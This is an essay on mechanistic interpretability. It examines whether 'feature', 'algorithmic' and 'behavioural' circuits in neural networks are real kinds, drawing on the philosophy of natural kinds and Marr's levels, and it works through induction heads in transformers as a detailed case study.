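# Whether feature, algorithmic and behavioural circuits are real kinds in neural networks

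## Three ways of describing a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what neural networks do by working out what happens inside them. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of multiplications and additions that use stored values called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what each weight is for. Researchers therefore have to study the finished network much as a biologist studies an organism. One thing they look for is a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together do some job.

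An analyst can describe a circuit by what it represents, such as a curve in a photograph, by the procedure it carries out, or by the behaviour it produces in the model's output. It is much less clear whether networks contain three corresponding kinds of object, as the terms "feature circuit", "algorithmic circuit" and "behavioural circuit" can suggest.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant findings come from transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation with a thousand entries is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space. A weighted sum of the activation's entries measures how far it lies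 along a direction.

The residual stream is the activation that runs through the whole network. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains that, leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream at any layer therefore equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that earlier parts have added. Because the contributions add up, an analyst can examine them one at a time. Each part has a read side, meaning the patterns in the stream that it responds to, and a write side, meaning what it adds when it responds, and the two need not match.

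The parts that add to the stream are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a "query" from the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from each position it can draw on. It gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query more closely, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, usually to produce a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The entries of that longer list are the layer's neurons. Roughly, according to Barez and colleagues, attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform features and retrieve facts.

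### Features, and the tools for finding them

A feature is a part of the network's internal state that represents some property. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, but while some neurons fit, many do not. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spreads across neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this storage of a feature across many neurons superposition. The network presumably does this to fit in more features than it has neurons.

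Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, deliberately produced the effect. They trained tiny networks to compress twenty made-up features into five dimensions and then recover them. A linear network kept only the five most important features. A network with one nonlinear step at the end did the same when all the features were active at once, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, even though the overlap caused interference. Superposition is a widely used explanation for why some neurons in large language models respond to several unrelated features, but it is still a hypothesis.

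If features are overlapping directions, something has to pull them apart. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on another network's activations. It turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* of items called latents, and then rebuilds *h* from *z* with a decoder *D*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The few that stay active each contribute one direction from a learned dictionary. Many latents turn out to be readable: one may be active only on text in a particular language, for instance. But a dictionary that rebuilds the activations well need not be the only one that does, a caution that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims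 to Generalise*, press against the habit of treating latents as the network's own vocabulary.

A direction can track a property without the network using it, so researchers intervene to test whether the network does. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a part and see what the model can no longer do. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and see how the output changes. Both methods give causal evidence, but it is easy to read too much into the results. An ablation result may not hold for other prompts or other kinds of removal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that when an attention head is ablated, later parts of the network can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. Even a clear effect shows only that the part matters, because several accounts of what it does may predict the same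 effect.

### The three labels

A *feature circuit* is a circuit described by the property it detects or represents. The standard example is the set of neurons and weights in InceptionV1 that detects curves.

An *algorithmic circuit* is a circuit described by the procedure it carries out. The usual example is a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock). Researchers worked out its internal method and described it in trigonometric terms.

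A *behavioural circuit* is a circuit described by the output behaviour it produces or controls. In the best-known case, a group of attention heads lets a language model finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Like any other circuit, a behavioural circuit consists of internal parts, whereas purely behavioural testing looks only at inputs and outputs.

All three definitions speak of how somebody describes a circuit. None mentions a difference in what the circuit is made of, and the curve detectors show why that matters. Each of these neurons responds to a curved line or boundary, with a radius of about 60 pixels, in one particular orientation. Together the family covers the full circle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves, and the first four concern what makes them fire:

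- Images generated to excite a neuron as strongly as possible come out as curves.
- The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves excite it near the right orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
- When a photograph rotates, one detector gradually falls silent and its neighbour in the family takes over.

These arguments concern what the neurons represent, and they are why the circuit is the standard example of a feature circuit. The other three concern how the curve detectors work and how the network uses them. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network detects curves. A full curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connections from early detectors of similar orientation are positive and lie along the shape of the curve, so the neuron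 in effect checks for a matching tangent at each point. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. The researchers then set all the weights by hand according to this understanding, and the resulting circuit behaved much like the original. They also found that later neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors.

So the textbook feature circuit comes with an algorithm, which is part of the evidence for the feature. Researchers did not have to find a different circuit to describe that algorithm. The account still leaves many small weights unexplained and cannot rule out a response to some rare second stimulus. It also does not extend to the model's final answer, so it explains little about behaviour beyond what later neurons do with the signal.

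### Where the labels come from

*Zoom In* treated features and circuits as its basic units, and defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network with neurons or directions as its nodes and the weights between them as its edges. It also claimed universality, meaning that similar features and circuits form in different models. It did not divide circuits into three kinds, and it uses terms that the three labels would later separate. For example, it describes its curve circuit as connecting features, and the weights as containing "meaningful algorithms".

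Later surveys sort the field along other lines. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, keep features, circuits and universality as categories, and note that researchers have since allowed whole attention heads and other components as nodes in a circuit. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, treat features as the units of representation and circuits as the units of computation, and call patterns that recur across circuits "motifs". Barez and colleagues distinguish research that looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a whole dataset from research that traces how features interact to produce the answer to one input.

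None of these works contains the three-way split, and no paper seems to have introduced it. It is best treated as an informal way of sorting circuits by what each study set out to explain. A team that starts with a dataset of sentences to complete will probably name its circuit after the completion, and one that starts with the images that most activate a neuron will probably name it after what those images share. That would explain the different labels even if the circuits themselves did not differ.

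General definitions of a circuit also combine the three descriptions. Rai and colleagues define circuits as "meaningful computational pathways that connect features and facilitate specific LM behaviors", which makes computation, features and behaviour aspects of every circuit. A definition cannot establish what networks contain, but this one does not suggest that there are three separate kinds of circuit.

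*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) uses "feature circuit" in a different sense, for a circuit whose nodes are fine-grained features rather than coarse components such as heads and MLP layers. Marks and colleagues built thousands of such circuits to explain model behaviours. By the definitions above, these circuits are behavioural circuits.

### What "feature" refers to

The first problem with these labels is that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction in activation space, an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a node in a circuit diagram, depending on the author. Formal definitions also differ. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number computed from what the network receives. Rai and colleagues define it as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace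 of the network's representations as a feature and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. They considered three and worked with the idea that a feature is whatever would get its own neuron in a large enough network. They also wanted the word to cover "action" neurons, which help to produce particular output words. If these neurons are features, then "feature" also applies to the write side and includes part of what "behavioural" was meant to cover.

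A toy example in the post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, by a co-author of the modular-addition work, shows how much the number of features can depend on the analyst. A network must classify images as showing a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. An analyst can describe its internal state with two features, redness and cubeness, or with four, one for each type of object. If the network has seen only twenty images, twenty features also work, one per image. The post suggests that a sparse autoencoder might go from two features to four to twenty as its dictionary grows. The two-feature description looks most like the program the network runs, but the four-feature one is a good way to divide up the cases for testing. According to the post, the right choice depends partly on the purpose of the description.

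Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, a neuron or direction is a vehicle, and the curve it represents in a photograph is its content. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) found that the founding papers use "feature" in both senses. *Zoom In* says that weights connect features, which can only be true of vehicles, and also that the network recognises "dog related features", which are contents. What a model represents and which parts of it do the representing are therefore separate research questions, and they may need different methods.

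A reader's comment under Williams's post raised a subtler ambiguity. Some methods pick out features by their local statistics and others by their effect on the whole computation, and the two kinds of method may not pick out the same ones. A sparse autoencoder uses local statistics, since it is trained only for sparse and accurate reconstruction, while steering and ablation test a feature's effect on the whole computation.

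The philosophical notion of representation connects these ways of describing a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something external and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. On that account, a direction that correlates with curves does not represent them if nothing downstream uses it. Showing that a circuit represents something therefore requires saying something about how the network uses that circuit.

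### Three kinds, or three questions

This leaves two ways to read the labels. On the first, they name kinds of circuit, and networks would contain feature, algorithmic and behavioural circuits as a body contains different tissues. The members of each kind would share something beyond the label, so knowing a circuit's kind would help to predict, for example, how it responds to ablation or whether it recurs in other models. (Philosophers have theories of what makes a kind "natural" in this sense.) A circuit that fits two labels would then be a borderline case or a compound of smaller circuits.

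On the other reading, the labels correspond to three questions about any circuit: what it represents, how it computes, and what it makes the model do. Hu and colleagues lean towards this reading. They distinguish whether a network holds some information, whether it uses that information, and what role a given part plays in that use, and they treat these as successive steps in studying a single mechanism. If this reading is right, a circuit would ordinarily fit all three labels, and one with only a single label would usually not have been fully studied.

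If feature, algorithmic and behavioural circuits are distinct kinds, closer study should settle the doubtful cases, either by placing a circuit in one category or by splitting it into parts that each fit one. If the three labels instead correspond to different questions about a circuit, closer study should keep producing answers to more than one of those questions about the same parts, as it did with the curve detectors. But the curve detectors are in the early layers of a vision model, far from its output, and a language model that completes sentences or refuses requests may well be organised differently.

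## What would make the division real

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a kind, and whether feature, algorithmic and behavioural circuits are separate kinds depends partly on the answer. On some accounts, a circuit that fits two labels counts heavily against the division, while on others the overlap hardly matters as long as each label helps researchers predict something.

### Carving at the joints

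The usual image for a real division comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates describes two procedures, bringing things together and dividing them again by classes. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, the division should go "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part as a bad carver would. In this image, the joints exist before anyone starts carving. Socrates' example is a pair of speeches that treated madness as one thing and then divided it, as a body divides into left and right. On the left was a blameworthy kind of love, and on the right a divine love with the same name.

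In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". They argue that its architectural parts are poor candidates. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers are too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over several of them. Sparse autoencoders don't rely on these units, but they have other problems. A dictionary of 16 million latents missed a good deal of the information in GPT-4's activations. When researchers replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

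Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. The image of joints belongs to the first step, while the labels "feature", "algorithmic" and "behavioural" belong to the second. A network could have real boundaries between its parts without those parts falling into three kinds, just as the joints of a skeleton separate its bones without showing how many kinds of bone there are.

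On the second step, Sharkey and colleagues note that a description can cover what activates a part or what happens after it activates, and should preferably cover both. Analysts who call something a feature circuit have usually described what activates it, while those who call it a behavioural circuit have usually described what happens afterwards. Each label may therefore reflect half of a description.

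### The objection to one true decomposition

Williams and colleagues think the metaphor of carving a network at its joints misleads researchers. It suggests that a network has a single natural decomposition, whatever anyone wants to explain about it, and they see no good reason to assume this. Biologists work without that assumption. One researcher may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity within a larger mechanism, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more properly *the* mechanism than the other.

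Williams and colleagues suggest replacing the assumption with explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often takes several models that divide it up differently and serve different aims. Researchers would then judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs might not be the best for detecting deception. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations more or less finely, which is a failure only if one level of detail is correct.

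This is a good objection to the claim that only one division is correct, but some divisions can still be better than others. A decomposition that supports no predictions fails by the pluralists' own standard. The biological example also fits the three labels badly. An ion channel is part of a neuron, but a feature circuit need not be part of an algorithmic circuit. In the curve detectors, both descriptions applied to the same neurons and weights. To defend the labels, a pluralist would have to show that several classifications can apply to the same things at the same level.

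### Clusters and what holds them together

The most influential account of natural kinds in the life sciences comes from the philosopher Richard Boyd. As Onishi and Serpico (2021) explain in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Boyd was responding to the worry that if no sharp boundary separates a category's members from non-members, the grouping may be made by people rather than found in nature. Boyd answered that the members share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. A member can lack some of the properties, but the category still supports predictions because the mechanism makes the rest likely.

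On this account, research into mechanisms can correct a classification. Psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if they find two mechanisms behind it, and merge major and minor depression if they find that a single mechanism is behind both.

Boyd's account sets a fairly high standard for the three labels. Feature circuits would have to share a cluster of properties besides detecting something, and something about training or architecture would have to hold the cluster together. Without such a cause, the label would only be a way to sort circuits. As a hypothetical example, training might tend to build detectors early because many later parts of the network can use them. Early formation, a place in the lower layers and a wide range of uses would then go together for a reason, and "feature circuit" could be a natural kind even if some circuits were hard to classify.

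Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, doubts that mechanisms can make the division real. He argues that where one mechanism ends and another begins, and whether two mechanisms are of the same type, depend "partly but ineliminably" on convention. His reason is that a mechanism is always *for* something, and what counts as one of its parts depends on what it is for.

Onishi and Serpico separate three difficulties in his argument, and all of them have counterparts in networks. The first is where to draw boundaries. In a circuit that finishes a sentence with a name, an analyst has to decide whether to include parts that only record which word came before. The second is how much detail to consider. Two circuits that both copy a word forward may count as the same type at that level of description but as different types when an analyst compares their weights. The third is that causes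 and results do not match one to one. Different causes can produce the same cluster of symptoms in HIV infection, and in late syphilis a single cause can produce different clusters depending on context. In networks, two training runs might reach the same circuit by different routes, and one circuit might produce different behaviour on different prompts. An analyst who sorts circuits by origin would then group them differently from one who sorts them by what they currently do.

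Of the three labels, "behavioural circuit" has the weakest claim to name a real kind. If every mechanism is for something, then every circuit contributes to some behaviour, and the label does not pick out a distinct group. Two analysts who start from different behaviours could also draw different boundaries through the same attention heads without either being wrong. But Craver's claim is that convention is only partly involved. Once somebody has chosen the behaviour to explain, experiments can show which parts contribute to it, and convention does not change which ones do.

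Philosophers have tried to repair Boyd's account by dropping the mechanism. Khalidi (2018), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, treats a kind as a set of core causal properties that give rise to further ones. On that version, a label would have to pick out something causally basic about a circuit that explains other facts about it. Onishi and Serpico reply that the choice of which causal network to draw still depends on human interests. They also consider a weaker account, which requires only that the properties cluster stably for whatever reason, but find that it can't explain some of the inferences scientists draw about kinds. They conclude that any satisfactory account must include human interests, which seems right insofar as it means that the labels should not fail merely because analysts' purposes helped to draw them.

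### Kinds that cut across each other

Some philosophers have held that natural kinds form a strict hierarchy, in which two kinds overlap only if one contains the other, as mammals include whales. On this view, if a circuit belonged to two kinds and neither contained the other, at least one of those kinds would not be natural.

Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, gives a simple counterexample. Fleas are both parasites and insects, but neither category contains the other, because tapeworms are parasites but not insects, and flies are insects that Khalidi does not count as parasites.

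Khalidi argues that "parasite" is a real kind, although a defender of the hierarchy could deny that it is a serious one. The standard, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that researchers keep discovering things about a real kind that its definition did not contain. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that "poison" failed this standard, since poisons have little in common beyond the power to kill people who swallow them. But parasitologists have made discoveries that the definition of "parasite" did not contain, for example that particular triggers start the change from the infective stage to the parasitic one, and that further triggers start each later change inside the host. Chemistry also has divisions that cut across others. The division into solids, liquids and gases cuts across the periodic table, and the one into acids and bases cuts across organic and inorganic compounds.

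Khalidi attributes the compatibility of such schemes to the different interests behind them. Biologists who classify by descent want to know how organisms are related through time, while parasitologists want to know how organisms live together now. But a category that serves an interest still needs clear criteria, and it has to figure in regularities and explanations.

Overlap alone does not refute the three labels. Whether it is a problem depends on how much overlap there is and what someone claims for the labels. Fleas are both parasites and insects, but those categories cut across each other only because some parasites, such as tapeworms, are not insects and some insects, such as houseflies, are not parasites. If every circuit fitted all three labels, the labels would not cut across each other at all. They would describe properties that every circuit has, as every apple has a colour and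 a weight, and would not sort circuits into kinds.

"Parasite" and "insect" come from different schemes, and Khalidi accepts that categories within a single scheme may exclude one another. Overlap is therefore a concern for anyone who puts every circuit into exactly one of three categories. It is easier to defend the labels as three separate distinctions, which only requires showing that each has clear non-members and leads to discoveries of its own.

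The philosopher John Dupré is more permissive still. In *Disorder* (2025), he argues that classification is always relative to a purpose. Carpenters call several woods cedar because they resist rot and, in some cases, repel moths, although the trees they come from include a juniper and a cypress. Scientists likewise use more than two dozen definitions of a species, some based on evolutionary history and others on ecology, physiology or genetics. Dupré calls his view promiscuous realism. On this view, there are many overlapping ways to sort things, and the resulting kinds are real because they reflect properties the things have and often help people predict how those things will behave.

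The three labels could meet Dupré's standard quite easily. It would be enough if calling something a feature circuit helped with one job, such as monitoring, and calling it a behavioural circuit helped with another, such as steering. Franklin-Hall (2015) points out that even if pluralism is correct, classification is not supposed to be "anything goes", so a label that didn't help predict anything would still fail. But meeting this standard would not show that networks contain exactly three kinds of circuit, or that the labels matter more than ordinary alternatives such as sorting parts into attention heads and MLP layers.

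### Why the labels are not Marr's levels

A reader who knows some cognitive science may think that the three labels are old friends. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that a full understanding of any information-processing machine takes three levels of explanation. His example is a supermarket cash register:

- The *computational theory* says what the machine does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, among other things, the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the total.
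- The level of *representation and algorithm* says how. The register needs a way to write numbers, such as decimal digits, and a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying.
- The *hardware implementation* is the physical device that carries this out, whether mechanical or electronic.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to neural networks and names the levels computation/behaviour, algorithm/representation and implementation. Given these names, behavioural circuits might seem to belong at the top, algorithmic circuits in the middle and feature circuits at the bottom. One of the paper's examples of a claim about implementation adds to this impression. The claim is "here is a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject" (whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural), which sounds just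 like a description of a feature circuit.

Features and algorithms do not match two separate levels in Marr's scheme, because a feature is a representation and Marr put representation and algorithm on the same level. Marr kept them together because the choice of algorithm often depends closely on the choice of representation. For example, the number thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and a procedure that multiplies easily in the first two is of little use in the third. In He and colleagues' example, the neurons belong to the implementation level, but what they encode belongs to the level above, along with the algorithm that uses it.

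Behavioural circuits do not fit Marr's top level much better. A computational theory describes a task and explains why a certain mapping from input to output is right for it, without reference to parts. Any circuit consists of parts, so anyone who identifies a behavioural circuit has already said something about implementation.

Even if the labels had matched Marr's levels perfectly, this would not have supported the view that they name kinds. Marr's levels do not sort machines into types, since a single cash register has all three. Marr did not treat the number of levels as fixed, either. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he listed four, with an extra one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and in his later book he said only that three is perhaps the most useful number.

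Marr argues that the levels are only loosely connected, so some phenomena need explanation at just one or two of them. The afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb is mainly a matter of the eye's physical mechanisms. Explaining the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions in depth, also requires an account of the two interpretations. By analogy, a single label might be all that a researcher needs to explain a particular finding about a circuit. That would be a fact about the finding, since the other questions could still have answers for the same circuit.

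### Four tests

The philosophical accounts of kinds vary in strictness, but they do suggest evidence that researchers could collect. A close study of one circuit could provide some of this evidence, but the rest would require a survey of many circuits.

In a test of *separate manipulation*, researchers disable or alter circuits of one supposed kind and see whether those of another keep working, then try the reverse. Neuroscientists have split kinds this way for decades. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* describes how they separated declarative memory, for facts and events, from procedural memory, for skills. The argument usually starts with the patient H.M., whose hippocampus was surgically removed on both sides of the brain. H.M. could still read and write, but could no longer form lasting memories of new events. The same paper warns that such a dissociation does not always justify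 a split. Whether it does depends on how the underlying parts give rise to the capacities.

The warning applies with some force to networks, where researchers can ablate almost any two parts separately, which shows only that there are two parts. Evidence for two kinds would be a pattern across many circuits, in which researchers can disrupt one part without affecting another more often when the parts have different labels than when they share one. This test is harder to apply when one part has two labels. Researchers can usually change what a neuron responds to without changing its output weights, but that shows only that it has inputs and outputs, as every neuron does. Stronger evidence would be a detector that keeps working normally while the behaviour that usually goes with it fails, because separate machinery produces the behaviour.

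Boyd's and Khalidi's accounts both lead to a test of prediction. Knowing that something is a feature circuit should let researchers predict something else about it, such as how deep in the network it lies or when it forms during training. The prediction must not follow from the definition or from the way researchers found the circuit. For example, people often find behavioural circuits by working backwards from the output, so it would be unsurprising if those circuits lay near the output. A fair comparison would start from parts that researchers chose without regard to the labels. It should also include rival categories, because the three labels add nothing if, say, the difference between attention heads and MLP layers predicts depth just as well.

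A third kind of evidence is *clustering without labels*. Researchers would record the same things about many parts: what activates each one, how it affects the output, where it lies and what it connects to. They would then use a statistical method to look for groups, and only afterwards compare the groups with the labels. This would address the suspicion that circuits get their names from how each study began. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart and then working out what each part does, and starting with a human concept and looking for parts that match it. The second approach cannot help here, because it builds in the categories from the start.

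Boyd's account allows kinds to have vague boundaries, so the groups need not have gaps between them, but the parts should cluster more than they would by chance. The choice of measurements still matters, much as Craver would expect, because researchers who record only what activates each part will find groups of detectors whether or not detectors are a kind. A network might well contain clear groups unrelated to features, algorithms or behaviours.

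The last test is *agreement between methods of decomposition*. If a division exists independently of the analyst, methods that rest on different assumptions should tend to find it. Agreement between two sparse autoencoders would be weak support, since both assume that the network stores its features as directions and that few are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues also note that such tools analyse activations, while the mechanisms that act on those activations lie in the weights. A dictionary of directions can therefore supply many candidate features and still leave the algorithm unexplained. An analyst who relied on it alone might mistake the features it was designed to find for the network's natural parts. A method that works on the weights would be a more independent check.

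Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret, and here the pluralists have a point. If one method only divides the other's groups into smaller ones, the two may be describing the same structure at different levels of detail. If the boundaries cross, so that each method repeatedly separates parts that the other groups together, the idea of a single correct division is harder to defend. Even then, Khalidi or Dupré could accept both divisions, provided that each predicted something the other did not.

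## Induction heads, which detect repetition and copy

An induction head is an attention head that helps a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a story contains the name "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. Researchers have described induction heads as detectors of repetition, as a copying procedure and as the source of a general ability to learn from context, so they could be called feature, algorithmic or behavioural circuits. They are among the best-understood parts of any language model, which makes them a good first case for the tests.

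### From "A B … A" to "B"

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found induction heads in small transformers without MLP layers. Call the earlier pair of tokens A and B, and suppose that the text has just reached A for the second time. To predict B, the model has to find the position that follows the first A. But the initial encoding of B holds no information about the token before it. One head cannot solve this alone, because the score it gives to a position depends only on the contents of that position and of the current one. The model needs two heads in different layers, and they work as follows:

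1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it picks up the identity of A and adds it to the residual stream, in a different part of the space from B's own identity. B's position now carries the information "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head, which is in a later layer, computes a query from A. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at B's position and the head attends there.
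3. The induction head copies B's identity into the stream at the current position. This raises B's *logit*, the score from which the model computes B's probability.

None of these steps depends on what A and B mean, so the circuit should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right positions.

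### Which matrix detects and which copies

Each head has four weight matrices: *Q* for queries, *K* for keys, *V* for values and *O* for the output. If *x*ᵢ is the residual stream at position *i*, the head gives each position *j* that it can draw on the score

*x*ᵢᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *x*ⱼ

and turns the scores into attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then adds the following to the stream at position *i*:

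Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*OV*) *x*ⱼ

The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The *query-key matrix*, *Q*ᵀ*K*, determines where the head attends, and the *output-value matrix*, *OV*, determines what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the independence of these two products with a thought experiment in which someone runs the model once, records every attention weight, and then runs it again with those weights fixed. In a model without MLP layers, and ignoring rescaling, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

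In an induction head, the query-key matrix does the detecting. After the first layer, the stream at position *j* holds the encoding *e*ⱼ of its own token plus roughly *Pe*ⱼ₋₁, where *P* is the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The score therefore contains the term

*e*ᵢᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *P* *e*ⱼ₋₁

which compares the current token with the token *before* position *j*. If the combined matrix gives high values when those two tokens are the same, the head attends to whatever followed the earlier A.

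The output-value matrix, *OV*, does the copying. If *U* is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, attending to position *j* changes the logits by *U*(*OV*)*e*ⱼ. The head copies if this change mainly raises the logit of the token at *j*.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check both claims from the weights alone. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a matrix that maps tokens to logits, a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying is. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the two-layer model they studied, every induction head had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers had selected these heads by how strongly each drew on the previous-token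 head, which did not guarantee either result. The test is imperfect, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens that it should copy.

Detection takes more than one matrix, because the matching term contains *P* and so also depends on the output-value matrix of a different head. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the circuit to a minimal two-layer model that learns to look up the label of an item. They proved that under idealised conditions, such as all weights starting at zero, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In practice only three of these grew. One made each label attend to the item before it, one matched the query with the retrieved item, and one output the label. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the circuit formed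 slightly faster.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, found that detection in a larger, 12-layer model also depends on a constant that the first MLP layer writes into the stream. When they set that layer's output to zero, one previous-token head's attention to the preceding position fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. Both heads worked again when they replaced the output with its average, which kept only the constant and so carried no information about the text. Whether to count that layer as part of the detector is the sort of boundary question that Craver thought convention has to settle.

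### Three descriptions of the same heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave all three kinds of description. They specified a feature that the head computes, roughly the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and a simple algorithm that applies for any A and B. They also proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most of a model's *in-context learning*, its ability to make better predictions as it processes more of a text.

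Their definition of an induction head changed. They admit that in the earlier work they had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and named the heads in it. That sounds a lot like Boyd's account of a natural kind. For larger models, where they could not work out the mechanism from the weights, they defined induction heads by two properties on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (*prefix matching*), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*).

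This behavioural definition covers more than one algorithm. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method, in which an earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. This method doesn't require information at B's position that A came before it. The two circuits behave alike on the test but compute the result differently, so an algorithmic definition would separate them.

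Even in toy models, the textbook algorithm is only an approximation. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing heads' attention scores with idealised ones in two-layer models. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance the model lost when the researchers removed the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches of one token recovered about 65%, and matching on two tokens added another 10%.

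The evidence for the behavioural description came mainly from how models changed during training. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss (a measure, in nats, of how badly it predicts the actual token) at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the improvement rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. Afterwards, models were better at predicting "Dursleys" on a later appearance but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

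The researchers also changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding position, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models gained the same ability, which they otherwise lack, and deeper models gained it earlier. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared. They had no ablations for their large models. They acknowledged that something else, such as a more general ability to combine heads across layers, might form in the same window and account for part of the improvement.

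### Matching without copying

Olsson and colleagues' scores for individual heads suggest that some heads do one without the other, as we would expect if "detector" and "copier" were separate kinds. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a head that repeats text word for word scored 0.75 for matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which helps with translation between English, French and German, scored 0.85 for matching and only 0.20 for copying. It attends to the word in the earlier language that should be translated next, but does not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

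Copying without matching is much more common. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied, although ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads. Those heads copied a token to places where it was statistically plausible, regardless of what had followed it before. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) cite earlier evidence that nearly all heads can copy, and therefore identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. Several other recent studies also use this test alone, so "induction head" often means a head that meets the detection half of the definition.

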